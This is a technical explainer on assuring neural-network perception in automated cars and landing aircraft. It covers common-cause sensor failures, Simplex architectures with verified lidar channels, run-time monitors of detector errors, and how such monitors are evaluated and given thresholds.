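Reliability engineers have long used the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed share of each component's failures to a common cause. The 5% in the first illustration is a beta factor. Werling and colleagues note that estimating this factor from rare failures is difficult. For example, about 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for one channel. But with a beta factor of 5%, 3,000 encounters contain only 0.15 shared misses on average, so 86% of such tests would show none. Demonstrating directly that shared misses stay below 5 in 100,000 takes about 60,000 encounters, as many as testing the complete system would.

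Engineers can instead look for the shared causes and measure each channel under each of them. A miss rate of 5% in fog shows up within a few hundred foggy encounters. The hard part is then finding the causes, especially those that act only in combination.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the search with four factors that might affect the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. In 100 simulated trials that changed one factor at a time, the other vehicle's angle appeared to make no difference, because it was varied only at low speed, where it had no effect. When they tried all 16 combinations of high and low values, 96 trials were enough to show that the angle mattered at high speed. They also advise keeping a weak factor in the model if it affects several sensors, because it can then matter for the system as a whole.

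### BMW's hundredfold saving

The BMW framework includes an example in which redundancy reduces the necessary test data by a factor of 100. Three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2),

which gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, two-out-of-three voting misses 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Someone who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to arrive at the same estimate.

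The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which the 1,000 encounters are far too few to confirm. If all three sensors shared 5% of the best one's misses, that would add 5 misses in 100,000, more than four times the original estimate. The example also assumes that the encounters are representative and that the rest of the system works perfectly. Its result is an average estimate, without the 95% confidence that the usual test provides. Werling and colleagues call independence a first assumption and chose the numbers as an illustration, so the factor of 100 was not measured on BMW's car.

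The full framework models dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows that usually run from causes to effects and probabilities for each effect given its causes. In one example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane. The car's speed and the vehicle's angle and position influence the distances at which camera, lidar and radar detect it. Two sensors must detect the vehicle before the voter can act, so if they detect it at 40, 25 and 10 metres, for instance, the voter can act only at 25. A simulation then calculates the collision speed and the risk of injury. Because the car's speed influences all three sensors, the model includes the cases in which they all react late.

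In 100,000 simulated encounters, the probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 in 100,000. At the example's rate of one encounter every 50 hours, this gives about 1.1 such injuries per million hours, more than seven times the assumed rate for human drivers across all scenarios. Voting alone was therefore not enough. High speed contributed most to the risk because it shortened the detection distances and lengthened the braking distance. Werling and colleagues propose limiting how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

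The model can represent only the shared causes that engineers have found. In one fitted example, the known influences explained about 48% of the variation in a sensor's detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the simulation treated the rest as independent noise. If part of that noise comes from something that affects several sensors, such as an unusual surface, the simulation underestimates how often they are late together. The framework can model correlated noise, but only after someone has noticed the correlation.

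Redundancy doesn't reduce the development effort. Under ISO 26262, engineers may develop a channel less rigorously only if it can meet the safety requirement alone, and a channel that occasionally misses objects can't meet it alone.

### A simple channel that can overrule the network

BMW's production car adds a comfort channel, which combines all the sensors and normally drives the car. The car switches to a safe fallback path if two or more of the individual sensor channels indicate that it is violating safety limits. In BMW's example, the individual channels are neural networks too, so nobody can prove them correct. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, replaces them with a channel simple enough to verify.

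Simplex combines a capable but unverified channel, a simple verified one and a rule for switching between them. The switch has to happen while the simple channel can still keep the vehicle safe. Designers therefore define a set of safe states and prove that, from each of them, the simple channel has an action that keeps the vehicle inside the set. For a car approaching an obstacle, a state is safe if the car can stop within the remaining distance.

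*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the pattern to obstacle detection. The capable channel is Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The simple channel uses Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that contains no neural network. The algorithm works from the ground upwards and calculates the slope between neighbouring laser points. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on the back of a car. If two beams hit the car, the slope rises from 0° to 90° in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more. The algorithm reports an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10° in one step, so it can't miss the car.

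The proof assumes that every beam returns a signal, that the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, and that at least one laser point lies on the road in front of the obstacle. Under these assumptions, the proof gives the distance from which the algorithm always detects an obstacle of a given height.

The switching rule compares the two channels' results. If the lidar channel reports an obstacle that Apollo has missed, and the car might hit it within the time it needs to stop, the car brakes. The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the guaranteed detection distance, D. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

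v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the deceleration and L the delay. For an obstacle 75 centimetres high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres in clear air.

Bansal and colleagues then simulated 2,400 approaches to a stationary vehicle. Below the speed limit, runs with injected detection faults had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the first moment. They also tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. After manual inspection, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into parts, which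 left no misses. The 7,565 obstacles include the same vehicles in successive frames, so they represent far fewer separate encounters, and the geometric proof is stronger evidence.

Neither covers bad weather. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 10 metres lowers the speed limit to about 44 km/h. At 1 metre, the lidar can't detect the road, because its lowest beam meets the ground 3.9 metres away, so the guarantee no longer holds. The rule is probably too pessimistic, since it ignores that nearer objects return stronger signals, but the car does need a way to measure the lidar's current range.

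### Letting the verified channel use the network's lanes

The simple channel can also stop the car unnecessarily, for instance for a vehicle parked in the next lane, because it does not know where the lanes are. Safety engineers normally forbid a verified channel to rely on an unverified network, so the simple channel cannot get lane positions from one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this rule under certain conditions.

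In a graph of the software, arrows show how one function depends on another. The verified channel may use a network's output if no path of arrows connects that network to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition. The channel may not use a stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its check. It also may not use functions that depend on the detector's output, since these would create a loop.

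With correct lanes, the original guarantee still holds when the obstacle detector fails. If both functions fail, the risk is higher than in Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes a system failure directly, f₂ the probability that an unchecked detector fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the verified channel. The risk with both faults present is then

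f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃,

compared with f₁ in Perception Simplex. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Without any verified channel it would be 0.6.

Under this definition, lane and obstacle detection can count as independent even if they depend on the same sensors or the same early layers of a network, as long as neither uses the other's output. A fault in such a layer could make the network miss an obstacle and also shift the lane boundaries, so that the verified channel places the obstacle in the next lane and doesn't brake. In their tests, Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work and the lanes are correct. But a single end-to-end network supplies both lanes and obstacles in their main experiment, so a safety case would need evidence that the two outputs rarely fail together.

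The verified channel brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. In simulations with an undetected obstacle in an adjacent lane, the car completed 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 under Perception Simplex. With the network alone, it completed all 10, in about 10.5 seconds instead of 15. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone but always stopped under both Simplex versions.

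Information can also flow the other way, with the verified channel sending the planner the missed obstacle's location. The car then brakes only if the planner's new path is still unsafe. In a separate simulation with different driving software, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. Nobody has yet tested both links together, and all these runs involved stationary obstacles.

### Hazards outside the simple channel's reach

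A channel that detects obstacles in the car's path will not brake for a stop sign, because the sign stands beside the road. The same applies to a police officer's hand signal or a closed lane without a barrier. The objection to Simplex is that it protects against the hazards that are easiest to define and relies on the network to interpret the scene.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs signs to complete its journey, but to avoid collisions it only has to know which parts of the road are occupied, not by what. A car that misses a stop sign could therefore still brake for crossing traffic. However, their guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A car at 50 km/h needs nearly two seconds to stop even under hard braking, and in that time a crossing car at the same speed travels about 26 metres. The crossing car may therefore still be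 outside the guaranteed detection distance of 21 metres, or hidden behind a building, when braking has to begin.

Partial protection can still prevent many deaths. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in each the automated system either failed to detect something in its path or ignored it. In one, the system ignored a pedestrian after changing how it classified the person. A channel that doesn't classify objects can't make that error. Four crashes are too few to show how common such failures are, but all four involved the hazard that the simple channel covers.

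Perception Simplex also allows engineers to add more verified functions. For stop signs, the most practical is probably a short program that compares the car's position with a map of every known stop line and starts braking if the planner hasn't. Engineers could verify that program, but the car would still depend on the network to detect any sign missing from the map.

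## Choosing a run-time monitor

When a stop sign is not on the map, the car needs a run-time monitor to recognise when the network's output is unreliable, but no single monitor catches every kind of bad input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues) therefore sorts monitors by the threat each one addresses.

### Three difficult pictures of a runway

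An operational design domain (ODD) violation is an input from outside the ODD. In this scheme, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from inside the ODD but differs from the training images. The remaining threat is an ordinary-looking input on which the network fails. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as all the inputs on which its answer is correct. Any input that leads to an error is out-of-model-scope (OMS), whatever it looks like.

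| Picture | Inside the ODD | Like the training images | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, aircraft 6° to one side of the runway's axis | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Clear day, runway surrounded by fresh snow, which no training image shows | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Clear day, grass around the runway, detector boxes the parallel taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |

The detector may well find the runway from 6° to the side, because the 4° limit is an engineering decision that does not affect the network. It may also find the runway despite the snow. A monitor that rejects the first two pictures therefore sometimes discards a correct answer. If it checks only for unusual inputs, it also accepts the third picture, where the detector's answer is wrong.

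The developers' choice of training data determines whether the first picture resembles it. Dario and colleagues removed about a third of the runway training images, which lay outside the landing cone. If those images had stayed in, a monitor trained on the same set would have treated such approaches as normal.

Other researchers use these terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses OOD for inputs outside the ODD, for gaps in the training data and for things the network learned badly. Two papers that both report "OOD detection" may therefore describe tests for different things.

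### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor compares measurements with written limits. For the landing system, satellite navigation supplies the aircraft's position and inertial sensors supply its attitude. A short program calculates the six values that define the landing cone and checks each against its range. The program takes almost no computing time, and engineers can verify it like any other software.

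The main difficulty is providing the sensors, because the monitor can't check a condition that nothing measures. Dario and colleagues could check only the landing cone, since their images came without weather data. The stop-sign car would need to measure visibility to enforce a limit on fog. Relying on certain sensors can also defeat the purpose of the system. If an aircraft carries a camera so that it can land when satellite navigation fails, a monitor that needs a satellite position fails at the same time.

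Engineers can also set limits on the image itself, such as a minimum contrast. Dario and colleagues learn these limits from the training images, which makes the check an OOD monitor. For each image, they calculate brightness, saturation, the number of edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. They fit a distribution to each property and treat the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%, as abnormal. If each of the four limits excludes 1% of normal images, the monitor rejects between 1% and 4% of them.

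This check needs only the image and can reject it before the network runs. It is suited to detecting noise, blur and unusual light. Ferreira and colleagues mention similar image processing that finds water droplets on a car's camera. But a van parked on the runway would hardly change any of the four numbers.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

Better-known OOD methods use values from inside the network or from its output. The simplest starts with the raw scores, z, that a classifier gives to the possible labels. The softmax formula turns them into numbers that add up to 1:

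pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest softmax value falls below a threshold. This requires almost no computation, but networks often give wrong answers with a high softmax value. One reason is that the formula depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the first label 98.7%, and so do scores of 2, −3 and −3, although the second set may reflect much weaker evidence.

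The energy score keeps that information:

E = −ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

It is about −10 for the first set and −2 for the second. With an alarm threshold of −5, the monitor would accept the first input and reject the second. The method takes as little computation as the softmax check, but an unfamiliar object that produces high raw scores passes both checks.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the values that an internal layer calculates from the image. During development, engineers record the average features, μ_c, for each label c and a matrix, Σ, that describes how the features vary together. The distance D of a new input with features f is given by

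D² = the smallest value, over all labels c, of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest label's average, in units of the normal spread. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that deviates by 0.5 in the first feature has a distance of 0.5, but the same deviation in the second gives a distance of 5. With 384 features, the calculation takes about 150,000 multiplications per label, which is little compared with running the network. The method's weakness is that it assumes each label's features form a single cloud. If stop signs by day and by night form two clouds, their average lies between them, where there may be no real signs.

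A nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption by measuring an input's distance to the closest training examples, but the computer has to store and search all the examples. A million examples with 384 features each take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on normal images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average difference between the original and rebuilt pixels is too large. This requires running a second network on every frame. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may still learn different features, so an image that is hard for the autoencoder may be easy for the detector. The monitor can also miss small objects that are badly rebuilt, because they barely change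 the average. A distant runway that covers 200 pixels, for example, makes up only 0.4% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

Dario and colleagues class only the autoencoder among these as an OOD monitor. They class the other methods as OMS monitors because those scores come from the network, so an alarm could mean that the image is strange or that the network has misread a normal one. After the developers retrain the detector, a monitor that uses only the image still works, while the others need new averages and thresholds. But the image-only monitor can't tell which unusual images the detector handles well.

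### Looking for signs of failure

A box monitor records the range of feature values that occur when the detector is right. Dario and colleagues take the features of each correctly detected runway in the training images, sort them into groups and store the lowest and highest value of every feature in each group. These limits define a box for each group, with one dimension per feature. If one group ranges from 2.1 to 3.4 in the first feature and from 0 to 0.8 in the second, a new detection with values of 2.9 and 1.5 lies outside that group's box because its second value is too high. The monitor raises an alarm if a detection lies outside every box.

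The method needs access to the network's inner values but no retraining, and the run-time check consists of simple comparisons. However, a single odd training example can stretch a box over a large empty region, so Guérin and colleagues leave out training images that the network misclassifies. Across their experiments, this step raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, even though one of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images. The share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

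A related method records only which neurons are active and raises an alarm at any combination that never occurred in training. This saves memory, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added neuron. Forty neurons have about a trillion, so engineers have to monitor only a few neurons or accept combinations that differ slightly from those recorded in training.

Engineers can also train a second network, called a mentor, to predict when the first will fail. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, a 2024 paper that uses this term, reports that a mentor can predict errors on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The mentor has to learn from failures, which are scarce if the detector is good. The 127 errors in the example above would be far too few, so developers have to collect failures from other images or create them artificially. A mentor trained on failures in rain may not warn of failures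 caused by low sun. Still, this is one of the few approaches aimed directly at missed objects, and Dario and colleagues cite a version built for traffic-sign detectors.

A monitor can also check whether detections are consistent across successive frames. A real stop sign doesn't vanish for three frames and return, or turn into a speed limit sign and back, so consistency checks raise an alarm when detections flicker or labels flip in this way. They also flag boxes whose size is implausible for their place in the image. These checks require little more than the tracker's records. However, they can't catch an error that stays the same from frame to frame, such as a faded sign that the detector never finds or an advertising board that it steadily reports as a stop sign.

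Some monitors run the network several times with small changes to the image or to the network itself and measure how much the answers differ. Ferreira and colleagues list this mainly as a defence against tampering. The repeated runs take a lot of computing time. At 30 frames a second, ten runs one after another must each finish in about 3 milliseconds.

### Reading what the network found

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) look for a reason to trust the output instead of a reason to doubt it. They note that guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists three things to monitor: the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. So far there has been no technical method for monitoring the internal representation.

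Their network locates the corners of a runway. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. An algorithm then breaks each description down into at most 8 of 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms. They compare how often each atom appears in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classify atoms that appear about equally often in all four as content, such as runway edges and markings. They classify the rest as style, such as the colours of one simulator.

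The monitor treats the image as unusable by default. Each relevant atom it detects can only raise its estimate that the image contains enough information for the network. Using 34 of the 512 atoms, it scored a random image section with a runway higher than a random section without one about 96% of the time.

A reviewer can look at the image patches behind each atom, which is an advantage over most methods that use internal features. But the test only compared sections containing the runway with sections where all four corners lay outside the picture. It did not examine whether the monitor detects when the network misplaces a corner, which is the more dangerous error in a landing. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" to mean missing features, whereas Guérin and colleagues use it to mean wrong answers.

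There is also reason to doubt that relying on content atoms makes a network accurate. The main network places 82% of its weight on them and has an average error of 4.4 pixels on the test images. A version trained without prior knowledge of other images places 80% of its weight on them, a difference within the statistical noise, but its average error is 7.4 pixels.

### From classifiers to detectors

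Researchers designed most of these scores for classifiers, which give each image one label, whereas a detector reports any number of boxes. For a runway detector with a single label, the softmax value is always e^z/e^z = 1, so it carries no information. Developers can use the detector's own confidence score instead, but that score may still be high for a box that cuts off the end of the runway.

A more basic difficulty is that the box monitor for runways cannot catch a missed object, because it examines only the features of detections. During a landing, failing to detect a runway is itself suspicious and can trigger an alarm. But a similar alarm for stop signs would usually be false, because most stretches of road have none.

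Unfamiliar objects cause errors in classifiers but not necessarily in object detectors. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must mislabel a frog. A stop-sign detector has no labels for the trees, shops and clouds that appear in its images all day, and it is correct to ignore them. A monitor that flagged every object unknown to the detector would therefore raise alarms constantly.

Finally, developers have to decide what counts as a failure. Dario and colleagues count an image as a failure if the detector misses a runway or reports one that isn't there, and they require an overlap of at least 0.7 between the predicted box and the true one. This works for images with one runway. In a street scene with ten objects, a detector that gets each object right 95% of the time gets the whole image right only 60% of the time if its errors are independent. A perfect monitor would then reject 40%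 of images, mostly because of objects that don't matter for driving.

A few methods address detectors directly, such as VOS, which uses artificial outliers during training. Ferreira and colleagues are cautious about the whole field because published results conflict and several methods performed much worse in a benchmark than their original papers had suggested.

### Monitors that state a rule

Consistency checks are easier to review if engineers write them in a formal language. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logical statements. A rule for the stop-sign detector could be:

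always (if a confirmed sign is more than 10 metres ahead, the tracker reports it again within 0.2 seconds).

A program can check this rule by keeping the last six frames. The delay is small, since a car at 50 km/h travels less than 3 metres in that time. Signal temporal logic, the usual version for machines, expresses these rules using measured quantities such as distance and speed. It can also give a margin, which shows how close the system came to breaking the rule.

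It is less suited to a list of objects that changes from frame to frame. Spatiotemporal Perception Logic, published in 2024, adds expressions such as "for every object" and can describe the relative positions of boxes. Such rules still apply only to what the detector reports. The one above applies to a sign after the tracker has confirmed it but can't reveal a sign that the detector never found. A rule can require an object to be present only if another source shows that it should be there, such as a map for a known stop sign or the flight plan for a runway.

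*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write monitoring rules without a detector. A general-purpose vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes have similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference pictures of a condition, and the condition counts as true if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of one of the pictures.

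In one example, the references show a robot gripper that has not grasped an object, and the rule is that it must never do so. The distances to the nearest reference in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The first three images satisfy the rule, and the fourth breaks it because the gripper has taken hold of the object. Kapoor and colleagues can set the threshold by conformal prediction, which again requires calibration images that match those in use.

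This saves engineers from training a new detector for every condition they want to mention. It also makes the rule depend on another neural network, whose similarity scores may not match the engineers' own judgment. The evaluation centres on robots handling objects that fill much of the image. A stop sign 80 metres away takes up so little of the image that the embedding might hardly change when the sign appears. For road signs, the method seems better suited to describing the scene, for example "this looks like a construction site", than to detecting the signs themselves.

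### Fuzzy rules for driving conditions

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn rules that link a detector's misses to conditions people can understand. Their monitor uses eight descriptions of each image: the weather, the type of road, the time of day, whether the picture is blurred or low in contrast, and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. It groups similar conditions into "data clouds", each represented by a typical example, p. An image with conditions o belongs to a cloud to the degree

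1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²),

where σ is the width of the cloud. This is 1 at the typical example and falls to 0.5 at a distance of σ. A rule for each cloud predicts whether the detector will miss something, and the rules that fit the current conditions determine whether the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor was trained on 6,127 images from the BDD100K driving dataset, using the missed detections of a YOLOv5 detector. It found ten clusters and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One represents dark city streets on clear nights, and the other represents certain city streets on overcast days. Excluding both gave a written operational design domain (ODD) that covers 87% of the 2,626 validation images.

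Salvi and colleagues then tested the monitor on the images inside that ODD. They counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a stopped car in the area ahead. These are some of their results, as shares of all images:

| Monitor | Misses caught | Misses not caught | Needless alarms | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% | 0.15% | 0.23% |
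| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 0.09% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 0.50% |

They conclude that their monitor increased safety more than the alternatives while preserving availability, but the figures support only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of the images with a miss. It caught none of the images with a hazardous miss, though the percentages imply there were only about 11 of these. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but in that test it raised needless alarms on 77% of all images, so no car could use it.

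Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions and left little for the monitors to catch. That is plausible for the hazardous misses but not for the others, since about 41% of the images still contained a miss. The comparison is also imprecise. All the monitors were applied to the same detector, so caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total for each monitor, but the printed totals range from 40% to 47%.

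The rules give two pictures with the same weather, road type and brightness the same verdict, even if the detector misses a car in only one of them. They are therefore more useful for finding weak conditions during development than for stopping individual errors on the road. They need more work even for development, because the written ODD excludes single values, such as a brightness of 18.167, where an engineer would need a range.

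### Whether to look for unusual inputs at all

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, because out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a poor substitute for error detection. They first object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. When they doubled the brightness of test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. If those images count as OOD, a perfect OOD monitor would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

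Their second objection is that the monitor accepts the network's errors on familiar images. They simulated a perfect OOD detector with 27 sets of unusual images and two networks. Even when the unusual images showed unknown objects, the easiest case, the detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors in most trials. It did worse with altered images and deliberate attacks. The ranking of real monitors also depended on what was measured. A box monitor caught the largest share of actual errors but didn't stand out at recognising unusual images.

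An OOD detector could miss a far larger share of errors on the road than in these tests, because unusual inputs are rarer there. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of ordinary images and on every image of an unknown object. If half of the test images show unknown objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only one image in 100 does, it catches 14%.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of alarm thresholds, also evaluates monitors against the network's actual errors. It notes that the network often gets some of its training images wrong, even though these are in-distribution by definition.

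One reason to keep OOD detection is that safety claims hold only within the ODD, as Hodge and colleagues point out. If a car leaves the ODD and the detector still gives the right answer, there is no evidence that its next answer will be right. They use the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads to show why the cause of an error matters. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so the car shouldn't rely on the detector at all. If a European sign is rare and appears in only a few training images, the developers need more data. If there were enough images and the network still failed to learn the sign, they have to change the training. A monitor that reports only that an answer is probably wrong doesn't distinguish between these cases.

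Another reason is that fog or sensor noise can distort the internal features that an OMS monitor uses to recognise errors. In Dario and colleagues' runway tests on damaged images, the simple check on image properties caught many failures that the box monitor missed.

The two positions are more compatible than the title of Guérin and colleagues' paper suggests. Guérin and colleagues object mainly to judging monitors by OOD detection, and they recommend including unusual images when testing how well a monitor catches errors. Error detection is the right measure for any condition that the developers can test. But a test result applies only to a mix of signs and weather like the one tested. An OOD monitor can warn that the mix has changed, even if the detector hasn't yet made a mistake. It is therefore useful as a check on the assumptions behind the tests, provided that nobody presents its detection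 rate as the share of errors caught.

The choice of monitor then depends on which threats the hazard analysis has identified:

| Threat | Monitor to consider first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place, position or weather for the system | ODD rules on position and weather measurements | Conditions that no sensor measures |
| Noise, blur or extreme light | Limits on image properties | Unfamiliar objects in a normal-looking picture |
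| Unfamiliar object or scene | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbour or autoencoder | Small objects, and unfamiliar ones whose features look normal |
| Ordinary image, wrong box or label | Box monitor or learned failure predictor | Errors with normal features, or unlike the failures used for training |
| Flickering objects and changing labels | Consistency checks or temporal logic | Errors that stay the same in every frame |
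| Object missed in every frame | Learned predictor of misses, second sensor or map | Objects that these sources miss too |
| Tampering with the scene | Repeated runs with small changes | Attacks that survive those changes |

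## Testing the monitor and deciding what an alarm does

A monitor that usually gives errors higher alarm scores than correct results can still make a car less safe, depending on where the developer sets the alarm threshold and how the car responds to an alarm.

### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually rate monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct result. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

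AUROC summarises a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds, but a car uses only one. Suppose monitor A gives 95% of misses higher scores than any good encounter, and the other 5% get the same scores as good encounters. Its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Monitor B gives 2.5% of good encounters higher scores than any miss, and ranks every miss above the remaining good encounters. Its AUROC is also 0.975. But A can catch 95% of misses with no false alarms, while B can't catch any until its threshold is low enough to raise false alarms in 2.5% of good encounters, or one every 20 miles at two signs a mile.

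Some researchers instead report the share of errors caught when the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. This sets a threshold, but the stop-sign car would have a false alarm every ten miles. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* adds that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists, but doesn't ensure that developers can easily find it.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measures that compare the system with and without its monitor. They need two scores for what happens after each input, S for safety and M for progress with the mission. Averaged over the test inputs, the measures are

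safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor),

residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor),

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard from the network's errors. In the simplest version, every uncaught error costs one unit of safety and every false alarm costs one unit of progress. For n test inputs, this gives

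safety gain = caught errors / n,

residual hazard = uncaught errors / n,

availability cost = false alarms / n.

If a caught error does no harm and a false alarm only wastes time, the share of errors caught is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard.

### One real alarm in 22

Suppose a detector misses 1 stop sign in 1,000, and the allowance derived from the hazard lets the car miss only 5 in 100,000. In 100,000 encounters the detector misses 100 signs, so the monitor has to catch 95 of them if the fallback always works. If the fallback prevents harm only 98% of the time, the monitor has to catch about 97% of the misses.

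Now suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm in 2% of the 99,900 good encounters, or 1,998 times. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are real. At two signs a mile, the car covers 50,000 miles in 100,000 encounters, so a false alarm comes about every 25 miles. The safety gain is 0.00095, the residual hazard 0.00005 and the availability cost about 0.02.

The monitor classifies 98% of encounters correctly, but 21 of every 22 alarms are false because misses are rare. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

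To show with 95% confidence that such a monitor catches at least 95% of misses, the developer has to test it on 59 misses, and it has to catch them all. If 1 encounter in 1,000 produces a miss, collecting 59 takes about 59,000 encounters, nearly as many as a direct test of the whole system. Developers can create misses artificially with haze or noise, but the result then applies only to artificial misses.

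### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more misses and raises more false alarms. The next table assumes that the alarm scores of good encounters and of misses follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 3.7 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.996, which would be an excellent published result.

| Misses caught | Misses left per 100,000 encounters | Good encounters with a false alarm | Distance between false alarms | Alarms that are real |
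|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 0.2% | 235 miles | 27% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.8% | 64 miles | 10% |
| 95% | 5 | 2.0% | 25 miles | 4.5% |
| 99% | 1 | 8.5% | 6 miles | 1.2% |

The allowance determines which row of the table applies, so a developer who cannot accept a false alarm every 25 miles needs a better monitor, a better detector or a milder response to alarms.

Developers can't choose the monitor's threshold using the data that built it. A box monitor, for example, never raises an alarm on the correct training detections that define its boxes, so its false-alarm rate on them is always zero. Developers therefore need a second set of images to set the threshold and a third to measure the result, because the threshold that works best on one set will usually do slightly worse on another. All pictures of the same sign or runway should go in the same set.

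The proportion of errors in the images used to tune a monitor also affects its threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* describes 864 trials with image classifiers, in which the researchers first chose thresholds by the F1 score. This score combines the share of errors the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are real. In 116 trials, the resulting threshold rejected every test image. The researchers attribute this to the imbalance between errors and correct results in the tuning images. If the classifier got 90% of those images wrong, for example, rejecting everything would give an F1 score of 0.95. On a road where the classifier is wrong in 1 encounter in 1,000, the same threshold would still reject everything, and the car could not drive.

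A monitor is also supposed to catch problems that nobody foresaw. If developers had examples of a problem, they would normally train the network on them. The same researchers therefore tuned some thresholds without the type of threat they then tested. They used nine threats, including unknown objects, blur and deliberate attacks, and left each one out in turn. A carmaker could do the same by leaving fog out of the tuning data and measuring how many misses the monitor catches in fog.

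### Half of the runway errors

The runway experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measures three monitors this way, alone and combined. Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of landing images. They removed training images taken from outside the landing cone, then trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of 5 other runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, with one runway in each image.

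Under their rule that any missed or false runway makes the whole image an error, the detector was wrong in 20.2% of images. (Its printed recall of 78.1% would imply errors in at least 21.9%, so the figures don't quite agree.)

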